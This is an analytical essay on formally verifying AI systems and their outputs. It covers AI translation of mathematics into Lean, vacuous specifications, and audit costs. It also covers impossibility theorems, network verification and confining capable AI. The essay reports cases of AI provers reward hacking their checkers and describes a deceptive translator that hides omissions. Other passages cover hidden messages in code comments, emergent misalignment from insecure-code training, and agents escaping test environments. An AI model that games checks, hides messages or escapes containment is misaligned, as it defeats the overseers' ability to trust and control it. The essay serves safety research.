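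Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better with one attempt at each statement and no tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83% of each model's statements, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge.

The result has weaknesses. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the numbers are strong evidence that accidental mistranslation of textbook mathematics is becoming rare. They also count against Andrew Dickson's doubt that AI would help much with specifications before the danger arrived.

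World models are a harder case because modelling a supply chain or a disease mostly consists of inventing definitions. The textbook statements mostly use concepts that Lean's library already defines, and the AI models were instructed to avoid inventing definitions.

Ordinary requests can also be more ambiguous than a textbook theorem. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of asking a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having AI infer the intended behaviour of old software from its code, and then write a verified replacement. If the code has a bug, the AI has to guess whether anyone wanted the resulting behaviour.

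Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, is nevertheless optimistic. In tests on large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. Another system turned the prose of internet standards into verified programs for reading 20 network formats. AI can write useful specifications for software. The remaining worry is what happens when developers train or select an AI for its ability to get drafts past a checker.

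### Rewarding drafts that pass

Keeping only the drafts that a prover can prove favours bad drafts, even if no AI is trying to cheat. Suppose one draft in ten is vacuous, and the prover succeeds with every vacuous draft but only 30% of the faithful ones. Then 27% of the proved drafts are vacuous. If the task is so hard that the prover succeeds with only 1% of the faithful drafts, 92% of the proved drafts are vacuous. This selection does the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones people most want AI's help with.

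Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect by running their GPT-5.2 agent with and without error messages from Lean. The messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and that the judges rejected for getting the meaning wrong also rose, from 9 to 76. The agent could use the messages to correct code that Lean rejected, but they contained no information about what the textbook meant.

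In one case, the agent mistranslated a theorem about complex functions. The theorem required that a function turn every loop into one that can shrink to a point without crossing zero, but the agent's version required this for at least one loop. A loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so the agent's condition excluded no functions.

With error messages on, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the extra attempts may not be the cause of the lower acceptance rate, but a long run is still a useful warning sign.

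AI provers have also exploited the checks themselves. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that one of their provers had exploited a vulnerability in a particular version of Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes checks that confirmed the file had valid syntax and the target theorem was unchanged, but let the prover edit everything around the theorem. During reinforcement learning, the prover began to pass by exploiting this freedom instead of proving the theorem. The developers wrote a stricter check and restarted training from the 80th step, after which the cheating largely stopped.

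These provers may have been optimizing only for a high score, and the second case shows that developers can fix a loophole once they know about it. Both cases also show why the trusted checker has to be small and control the whole file. But a better checker can't fix a weak specification, because a proof that a system meets a weak specification can still be valid.

This is a problem for a training method that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They would train a translator and a prover together, and count a translation as correct if the prover proves it and it helps to prove other statements, as the original does. The second condition works well for mathematics, because a vacuous theorem rarely helps to prove anything. It works much less well for safety specifications, which are useful because they reject dangerous plans. More plans can be proved to satisfy a weak specification, so it would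 look like the more helpful translation.

### An author with other aims

None of these experiments includes a translator that wants to mislead its users, so progress on honest translation is weak evidence about that case. The rise from 21% to 83% is a gain in ability, and an AI that translates well can also tell which omissions its readers are least likely to notice. If Soares is right that abilities generalize further than trained values, a future AI could be extremely good at writing faithful models but no longer be motivated to write them.

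Deliberate errors are also harder to find than honest ones, because there can be so few of them. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of a model with a million definitions. If 10,000 definitions contain honest mistakes, the reviewers will find about 100 and know that the model needs work. If the author has tampered with one definition, they have a 99% chance of missing it.

The author needs another system to exploit the gap. A planner with the same weights as the author might guess where the author would have left one. A separately trained planner with different aims might not know about the second inlet, but could still find it while searching for efficient plans. Separating the author from the planner therefore reduces the danger, but only while they have no common aim and no way to leave each other hints.

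### What still works when all the AIs share a flaw

Some of the proposed safeguards would work better than others if all the AIs drafting the models and specifications shared a flaw, which could be a misunderstanding or an aim.

**Human audit.** A person who reads the formal statements doesn't automatically share the AIs' flaw, so this safeguard can still work, but people make their own mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in the verification language Dafny for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70 to 75% of a set of translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. A majority of reviewers passed two translations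 in which an AI review using Lean later confirmed errors. Reviewers also lose much of their independence if they rely on an AI to explain the statements.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, so that people can decide which answer is right. Lahiri reports a small trial of this idea in which TiCoder wrote several programs for the same request, found inputs for which their outputs differed, and asked the user about those inputs. With its help, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, up from 40%. People find it much easier to say whether a particular answer is right than to read a formula.

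This safeguard cannot catch an error that every draft shares, because it raises questions only where the drafts differ. If every draft leaves out the second inlet, nobody is asked about it. Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini accepted all but 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. An expert who read 70 of the translations accepted by both models found three that were wrong.

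A second AI can **translate the formal statement back into English**, and people can compare the result with their request. This would reveal the reversed arrow in the tank's rule. The check fails if the second AI has the same misunderstanding as the first. One textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' study says that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent wrote this using Lean's symbol for an inverse, but Lean's library sets the "inverse" of a matrix that has none to zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. An AI unaware of this convention would translate the formula back into the original sentence. Gemini gave the agent's translation 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

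Translating a model back into English also does little to protect against omissions. If the model is incomplete, an accurate translation will be too, and the reader still has to notice what is missing.

**Checks against accepted science.** Dalrymple and colleagues would test an AI-written model by asking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. This works even if all the AIs share a flaw, as long as the published model covers the point in question and people or simple programs make the comparison. If a model of the factory's pond violates conservation of energy, comparing it with accepted physics will reveal the error, however many AIs approved it. But the check can't be used where no accepted model exists, and a mistake in the scientific literature could mislead both the AIs and the people checking them.

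Some mechanical tests are just as robust. To show that a world model isn't contradictory, the AI can supply one possible history that satisfies every assumption, and a simple program can confirm that it does. To find weak specifications, Lahiri uses correct pairs of inputs and outputs. The specification should accept each pair but reject it when someone changes the output to a wrong one. This method exposed the flaw in the "strong" specification, along with five labelling and copying errors that human reviewers had missed. It still works against a flaw that the drafting AIs share if people choose the examples and the wrong outputs. If the AIs choose them, they may leave out the same cases they left out of the specification.

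Developers can lose this independence without noticing. *MathForm* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, gives an AI judge the same instructions for filtering training data, rewarding the translator and scoring the final result. If those instructions overlook a kind of error, training won't correct it and the score won't show it. *FaithformBench* (2026), a set of test problems that includes translations by leading models from four companies, lists as a limitation that these translations inherit the models' errors and biases.

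### Auditing a million definitions

The safeguards that survive a shared flaw need people to do some of the work, so it matters how much. Suppose a world model has a million definitions and a specialist can check fifty a day, or about one every ten minutes. One pass takes 20,000 person-days, or about 90 person-years at 220 working days a year. A large company could afford that, but people would have to repeat the audit at every major revision, and monthly audits would occupy about 1,100 people full time.

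Ten minutes is also very little time for a definition that has to be right. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple imagined "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists auditing, with AI's help, a formal version of what science knows about the Earth. If 100,000 of them worked for a year on a million definitions, they could spend 22 person-days on each, which seems much closer to what careful scientific review requires. He thinks the assumptions beneath the proofs would be "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole, which suggests no single auditor would understand how they all fit together. A dangerous gap may lie between two definitions that are each correct, and a million definitions form about 500 billion pairs.

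ARIA hopes to need far fewer people. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of AI agents. By the earlier arithmetic, ten people without such tools would need nine years for one pass.

An AI judge could greatly reduce the work. Suppose 1% of the definitions are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. People would then have to read 108,000 definitions instead of a million, which would take about 10 person-years. But the judge would miss 1,000 wrong definitions. If the judge and the author share a flaw, the missed definitions would include the errors that the flaw produces, and a judge with aims of its own could choose which errors to let through.

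Proof can save auditing effort without trusting a judge. When a model is revised, the AI can prove that a rewritten definition is equivalent to one that people have already audited, and a checker can confirm the proof. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs, each matching an expert-approved translation with another version of the same statement. Their tools proved 113 pairs (62%) equivalent. If that rate held for a whole model, auditing a revision that changed only the wording would take about 35 person-years instead of 90. Revisions that change the meaning would still need a human reader.

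People can also audit the premises of one proof instead of the whole model. A proof has to cite every assumption it uses, so a small program can list them all without an AI deciding which ones deserve attention. If the proof that a mask factory makes only masks depends on 2,000 definitions, one specialist can read them in 40 days. But the list can only include what the author wrote down, so it won't show that the factory has a second inlet if the author left it out of the model.

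## Does verification cost grow faster than capability?

A list of a proof's assumptions is useful only if someone can produce the proof. Verification has always taken engineers a lot of work. If the work required grows faster than AI's ability to do it, nobody will be able to verify the most capable systems.

To verify a result, somebody has to state the claim in a formal language, find a proof, run a checker over the proof, and read the claim to understand what has been proved. The effort these steps require grows at different rates, and AI has so far done most to reduce the effort of finding proofs.

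### The bill for one kernel

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports the best-known figures for verification effort. seL4 is the operating-system kernel that confined the hostile camera software on the quadcopter. It has about 8,700 lines of C, which took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The top-level specification has about 4,900 lines and took about four person-months, so the proof work specific to seL4 took more than 30 times as much effort as writing the specification.

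Larger statements can take far more effort per line to prove. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues (2015) studied about 15,000 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*. Proof length grew roughly with the square of the statement's size, counting the definitions it relies on. The group had already found that human effort grows in proportion to proof length.

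A system of 10 million lines is about 1,150 times the size of seL4. If its claim is also 1,150 times as large and engineers prove it in one piece, under the square rule the proof would take about 14.5 million person-years. If they can split the system into 1,150 parts the size of seL4, as assume-guarantee reasoning does, the proofs would take about 12,600 person-years, plus the work of fitting the parts together. That is still far too much for almost any project, but the effort grows only in proportion to the code. The square rule describes three projects in which people wrote the proofs, so it may not hold for proofs written by AI.

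The time it takes to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. A checker that reads a million steps a second would finish a billion-step proof in about 17 minutes and a trillion-step proof in about 12 days. A thousand such machines splitting the work could check the longer proof in about 17 minutes. This is why Ammann wants ARIA's new tools to check proofs in parallel.

Finding a proof can take far more checking than verifying the finished proof, because the search may run the checker on every attempt. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) mention in *A benchmark for vericoding* that the company Harmonic used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

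The effort of stating and reading a claim depends on how many separate things the claim has to mention. In mathematics this number can be tiny. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl needed more than 100 pages to prove that such a set in three-dimensional space always has dimension 3. The formal statement of this theorem on Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers fits on one line, and a reader needs to look up little more than the definitions of "Kakeya set" and "dimension".

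The specification of the seL4 kernel is more than half as long as its code, because it has to describe each of the many different things the kernel does. A model of a power grid has to include every substation that matters. A regulator who doesn't trust the company's readers has to read the claim as well.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems seem to show that no amount of ability would be enough for verification. The oldest is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

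No procedure can determine, for every possible controller of the water tank, whether it is safe. For any program, one could write a controller that keeps the valve shut while it runs the program, then opens the valve for good if the program finishes. That controller is unsafe exactly when the program finishes, so a procedure that could judge every controller could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

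Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must give an answer for every program, but as Omohundro told Dickson, engineers only have to verify the programs they choose to build. For example, the theorem did not prevent Klein's team from verifying seL4.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show how to build a program that a given verifier can't verify. It takes as input a second program and a record of the verifier's work on that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "always halts", the first program runs the second on this same pair of inputs and returns a different answer. Otherwise, it halts immediately.

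If everything the verifier certifies is true, this program always halts, because it only runs programs that halt. But the verifier can never certify that it halts. If it did, someone could give the program a copy of itself and the record of that verdict, and the program would have to return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. Anyone who trusts the verifier can therefore prove that the program halts, even though the verifier can't.

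This limit does little harm to safety. A verifier that abstains blocks a harmless program but doesn't let a dangerous one through. Developers also rarely need a program built around its own verifier's records. People can prove what the verifier can't by assuming that it is accurate. They could build a new verifier that makes the same assumption about the old one, but another program would cause the same problem for the new verifier.

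*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) claims a limit on verifying single actions. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a string can be compressed. The complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits.

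Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the safety policy as one string *x*, and writes P(*x*) for the claim that the output obeys the policy. He proves that for any sound formal system and any large enough *n*, the system can't prove a statement of the form

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*.

If a formal system could prove that some string *x* has Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of at least *n* bits, a short program could search through the system's proofs, stop at the first one of this form, and print its *x*. That program only has to contain the rules of the system and the number *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. K(*x*) is then less than *n*, so the system has proved something false. Hasan concludes that no fixed system can certify all safe behaviour above a certain complexity.

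The theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem implies that the system can't prove that *x* is complex, but safety requires only a proof of P(*x*). Let *x* be a day's log from the tank, with 1,440 random sensor readings and the controller's response to each. The policy requires the valve to be shut whenever the reading is above 95. The log may be almost impossible to compress, but a simple checker can still confirm line by line that the controller followed the policy.

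Hasan recommends getting around the limit by having each output carry its own proof. If the conclusion were right, this would fail too, because nobody can attach a proof that doesn't exist in the system. This approach works for the tank's log because the proof was available all along.

Some policies, such as "this program never overflows the tank, however long it runs", cover infinitely many cases. Every sound formal system leaves some true claims of this kind unproved, so a verifier has to reject some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. This makes the verifier less useful but no less safe.

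### Proofs about networks

Someone with unlimited time could settle any precise question about the outputs of a neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic, which isn't true of arbitrary programs. The difficulty is how long it can take. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

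Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can compute

max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*),

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such unit for each condition in a puzzle outputs 0 only when the input satisfies them all. (Some further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1.) A tool that could always tell quickly whether the output can be 0 would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

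Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking a property is simple algebra once you fix which ReLUs are positive and which are zero, but 300 ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The tool still proved several properties because it could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

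Even a checker whose running time is proportional to a proof's length can take impractically long, because the proof itself may be enormous. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once on the input in question, but a proof that no violation exists may have to cover a vast number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. If NP ≠ coNP, as most computer scientists believe, some true claims about ReLU networks have only proofs whose length grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

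An annual competition measures the progress of verification tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams tried 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks on hardware of equal cost. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round, which compared tools for scalability and speed. A typical benchmark tests whether a slight change to the pixels of one picture can change the label the network gives it. Earlier rounds included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters.

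DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as the image classifier. The difference between what the classifier's guarantee covers and what people want from a chatbot is even larger. The guarantee covers only pictures that look almost the same as one given picture, which are a tiny part of what the classifier might see. People want a chatbot to behave well even on prompts that resemble nothing in its tests, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms.

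For networks that control machines, Ammann hopes to rely on certificates that AI can learn. A common kind assigns a number, somewhat like energy, to every state of the machine. If the number starts below some limit, never rises while the controller is running, and is above the limit in every forbidden state, the machine can't reach a forbidden state. Ammann notes that such certificates are much easier to check than to find. But the checker still has to confirm that the number never rises in any state, and when the controller is a network, this means verifying a property of that network. The method therefore suits small controllers but meets the same obstacle with large ones.

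### How much AI has cut the cost of proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in 2025 by Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes AlphaProof, a system that proved three of the five problems outside geometry at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved. Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

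Verified code came next. Bursuc and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark, use "vericoding" for the task of writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 such tasks and gave most of them to nine general-purpose language models, which usually had five attempts at each:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
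| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the routine proving, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. Verus checks programs in Rust, so a proof must also rule out numbers too large for the machine to store. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because developers trained them on mathematical theorems rather than programs.

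The models could easily write the programs but struggled to prove them correct. They failed more often as their solutions got longer, but the length of the specification mattered much less. Most of the tasks have solutions under 100 lines, yet at the best combined success rates, about 180 functions in a system of 1,000 like these would remain unproved in Dafny and about 730 in Lean. Arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, was even harder. With ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 48% of these tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

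These figures date from September 2025, and success rates have been rising fast. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs, the AI receives the program and its specification and only has to supply the hints the verifier needs. The best model solved 68% of the programs in June 2024. About a year later, the best model solved 89%, and nearly 97% were solved by at least one of the models tested. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* cautions that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether an AI can repair bad specifications or write proofs that fit into a large existing codebase.

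AI can already write much larger programs than that. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. She says the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability to write it.

Retrying is an easy way to close part of the gap. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a loop with four stages, from writing the code to finishing the proof. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the loop takes 4/δ attempts on average, or 40 when δ is 10%. The paper tests this formula on simulations of the same model, so it gives little evidence about real proofs. The expected number of attempts stays the same for longer programs only if δ does. If each extra 100 lines halved δ, 1,000 extra lines would multiply the expected number of attempts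 by about 1,000.

The 2026 results in mathematics are much more impressive. An early copy of Lean's leaderboard shows ByteDance's Seed Prover leading with 45 hard problems solved. A later copy shows Axiom Prover leading with 264, including the Kakeya theorem. The problem set seems to have grown in between, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions from an internal version of Astra. At the public price of another OpenAI model, the computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each, which the $2,000 does not cover. The manuscript is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages and read the formal statements and their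 definitions.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Harder problems can cost far more. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took a large swarm of agents and millions of dollars.

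About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 of those results had a Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors and plans to add more formal proofs.

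So even a company with an excellent prover released most of its results before it had formal proofs of them. Those proofs may just come later, but with a safety-critical system, people need the proof before they act on the result.

A machine can mark the answer only because the problem is stated in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdos* points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an example that a short program could test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* reports that, for its set of 68 open conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing collection and had AI write the other 18, which it warns may contain errors.

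### Weights, actions and artefacts

For the weights of a frontier model, verification cost does grow faster than capability. Developers often make a model more capable by making it larger, and in the worst case each extra ReLU doubles the number of on/off combinations to check. Suppose the amount of verification a fixed budget buys doubles every year. After about seven years, engineers could verify claims ten times as large if cost grows with the square of a claim's size, but only seven more ReLUs if cost doubles with each one. Existing tools do far better than this worst case on ordinary networks, and a very capable AI might find better methods. But it would also need a claim worth proving, and nobody can yet state formally what a chatbot's weights should guarantee. Small networks that read a gauge or steer a vehicle are much more promising candidates for verification.

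Verifying actions in the open world raises a different problem, because an AI that keeps trying new things will keep needing new assumptions. Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 plans a day, and one plan in 100 depends on an assumption that a specialist needs an hour to judge. Judging those assumptions would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 specialists working eight-hour days. Where engineers already have a good model, they can often prove a rule once and then apply it with very little computation. The tank's monitor, for example, only has to compare a sensor reading with 95, which it can do a thousand times a second.

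If the agents become ten times as fast, AI can write ten times as many proofs, but people now need 125 specialists to review the assumptions. Reusing approved assumptions in later plans would slow this growth, though some will go out of date as AI changes the world. Greater capability therefore makes it possible to write more proofs but also gives people more to read. People could have AI do the reading too, but then the guarantee would depend on that AI's trained values.

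Gains in AI capability can offset the work of verification when the claim to be proved about the AI's output stays short. A sorting program has to return the same items in the right order, and that requirement doesn't get longer as the program gets more sophisticated. Chip designers reported in 2023 that a tool had taken seven and a half hours to prove that a circuit for dividing 64-bit numbers was correct. Testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. The designers have to prove the design correct only once, however many chips the factory makes. Translating old C code into Rust also suits verification, since the old program already supplies most of the specification.

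An artefact like seL4 is in between, because its claim is long. If AI cut the 11 person-years of proving by a factor of 100, that work would take about six weeks, less than the four months that people spent writing the specification. Eliminating the remaining proof work would then save only another six weeks. Any larger reduction in work would have to come from shorter specifications, or from specifications that many products share.

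## Can capable AI be kept to code, mathematics and hardware?

The claims that stay short as AI improves are mostly about mathematics, software and chips. Anyone who doubts that people can write a trustworthy model of the world could therefore fall back on using powerful AI only for this kind of work.

Developers could restrict what the AI learns, what it may output, or what people do with its outputs. Restricting what it learns addresses the capability generalization problem most directly, because an AI that knows nothing about people has few abilities it could use against them, whatever happens to its values.

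### An AI that meets only a theorem prover

Dalrymple and colleagues would train the AI that writes their proofs only on mathematics and computer science, and would let it act only on a theorem prover. It could do nothing except add facts to a formal library, and it would learn to communicate with people only about formal statements and theories.

An agent that has never learned that it has overseers can't plan to deceive them. But the computer science literature covers networks, security flaws, and how developers train, test and contain AI. It also includes the 2024 paper. Developers could filter these subjects out, but an AI that verifies operating systems may need to know how attackers break into them.

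A search can also exploit the one system an agent interacts with, even if the agent is ignorant of the world. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe a small prover trained under similar conditions. While building it, they found invalid proofs that their interface to Lean accepted. They fixed the fault and rechecked every proof as a separate Lean file.

The 2024 paper's training plan loosens the restriction. A general language model would first index the literature, and other such models would translate it into formal statements. The prover trained on those statements would also be a large language model, though perhaps one whose training data covered only mathematics and computer science.

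### How the best provers are built

NanoProof learned from 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then from about 258,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on about 97,000 statements that AI had translated into Lean. With 16 attempts at each problem, it proved 50.8% of the olympiad and undergraduate problems in a standard test. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, has proved 99.6%.

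That comparison is unfair to the confined approach because NanoProof had a very small budget. Some stronger open provers start from a general model whose initial training alone cost about 1,000 times as much as NanoProof's entire development. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small provers that search could match large general models given equal computing power. The large system closest to the 2024 proposal is AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning inside Lean.

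The newest results favour general models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) put ordinary frontier models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and submits a proof. If the checker rejects it, the model summarizes what it has learned and tries again. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 and DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 43, while the specialized prover Leanstral 1.5 had proved 34. On another set, the DeepSeek model matched AlphaProof's score for less than $0.30 a problem. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also used general models without extra training, and proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

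The best provers are therefore now also trained on text about people, companies and AI oversight. For safety, a developer could choose a prover trained on less of this text, but nobody has shown how much weaker it would have to be.

### When narrow training spreads

A developer might instead take a general model and train it further only on code, hoping that this won't affect its behaviour elsewhere. The insecure-code experiments that Dalrymple cites show why this is risky. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code they hadn't asked for, without warning them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

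Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Later work found that some apparent cures only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when it was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. Models that received 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version also misbehaved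 when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. This is a problem for confinement, because a model restricted to code always works in the setting that brings out the bad behaviour.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also misbehave in other tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They gave it hints about how to cheat, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They then put the model in other roles, such as a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

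Removing the loopholes prevented the spread. A prompt stating that cheating was acceptable in this case also prevented it, although another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Jose and Stastny also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then described cheating favourably, but it ended up more misaligned than models trained without the documents.

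This is partly encouraging for AI provers, because a strict proof checker resembles the version of the task without loopholes. But provers have exploited flaws in their checkers before, and here about a hundred problems were enough to change a model's behaviour in unrelated roles.

The experiments are artificial. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) says it is still an open question whether reward hacking generalizes beyond code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the cause is also in dispute, and that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy.

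One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a harmful character that the model had already learned to represent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence for this in a model with 14 billion parameters. If that is right, an agent trained only on theorems might have no such character to strengthen. The experiments are therefore a reason not to rely on narrowing a general model, but they provide little evidence about a model trained from scratch on a narrow domain.

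### What a correct program leaves open

If developers can't limit what the AI knows, they can still limit what it outputs. But a proof that a program computes the right answer leaves its author more freedom than it seems to. Suppose an AI writes the software for a lock with a four-digit code:

```
for i = 1 to 4:
    if entered[i] ≠ stored[i], return "no"
return "yes"
```

The specification requires the program to return "yes" exactly when the entered code matches the stored one. This program satisfies it, and the proof is easy.

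But the program stops at the first wrong digit, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. A thief who can measure the delay needs at most ten guesses per digit, or 40 in all, instead of up to 10,000. A version that always compares all four digits would remove this clue, but both versions satisfy the specification.

Side effects are another gap. The specification covers only the answer, so the program could first save a file of every code people enter and then return the right answer. Engineers can prevent this by also specifying everything the program may read or write.

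The author can also hide a message in stylistic choices, such as the order of steps that work in either order, much as the spare digits of the mask design could hide one. Comments can carry more information, since a proof checker ignores them and engineers read them. For example, a comment might falsely claim that the lock program also works for six-digit codes. An engineer who believed it would install a lock that never checks the last two digits.

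A simple tool can delete comments and rename variables, and a specification with a unique answer would remove the remaining choices. Engineers can also require the program to take the same time for every guess. These measures are not difficult, but someone has to identify each gap first.

Mathematics leaves much less room. If people choose the theorem, they need only confirmation from the AI that it has a valid proof. The proof itself can stay in the sealed environment, which matters because proofs can be long. Moalla and colleagues accepted proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

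### Keeping the AI in

These checks also depend on keeping the AI sealed in, which Dalrymple calls "the easy part". He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI companies are already improving their security because they fear espionage. He expects them to reach the highest of the RAND Corporation's five security levels within a few years, though current technology can't achieve it. But in 2026, AI agents reached computer systems outside the environments where developers were testing them.

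Those failures don't rule out a good container, since Dalrymple agrees that the best ones don't exist yet. But RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its model weights from theft, while an AI that tries to escape starts inside the container and may be able to study it for as long as it runs.

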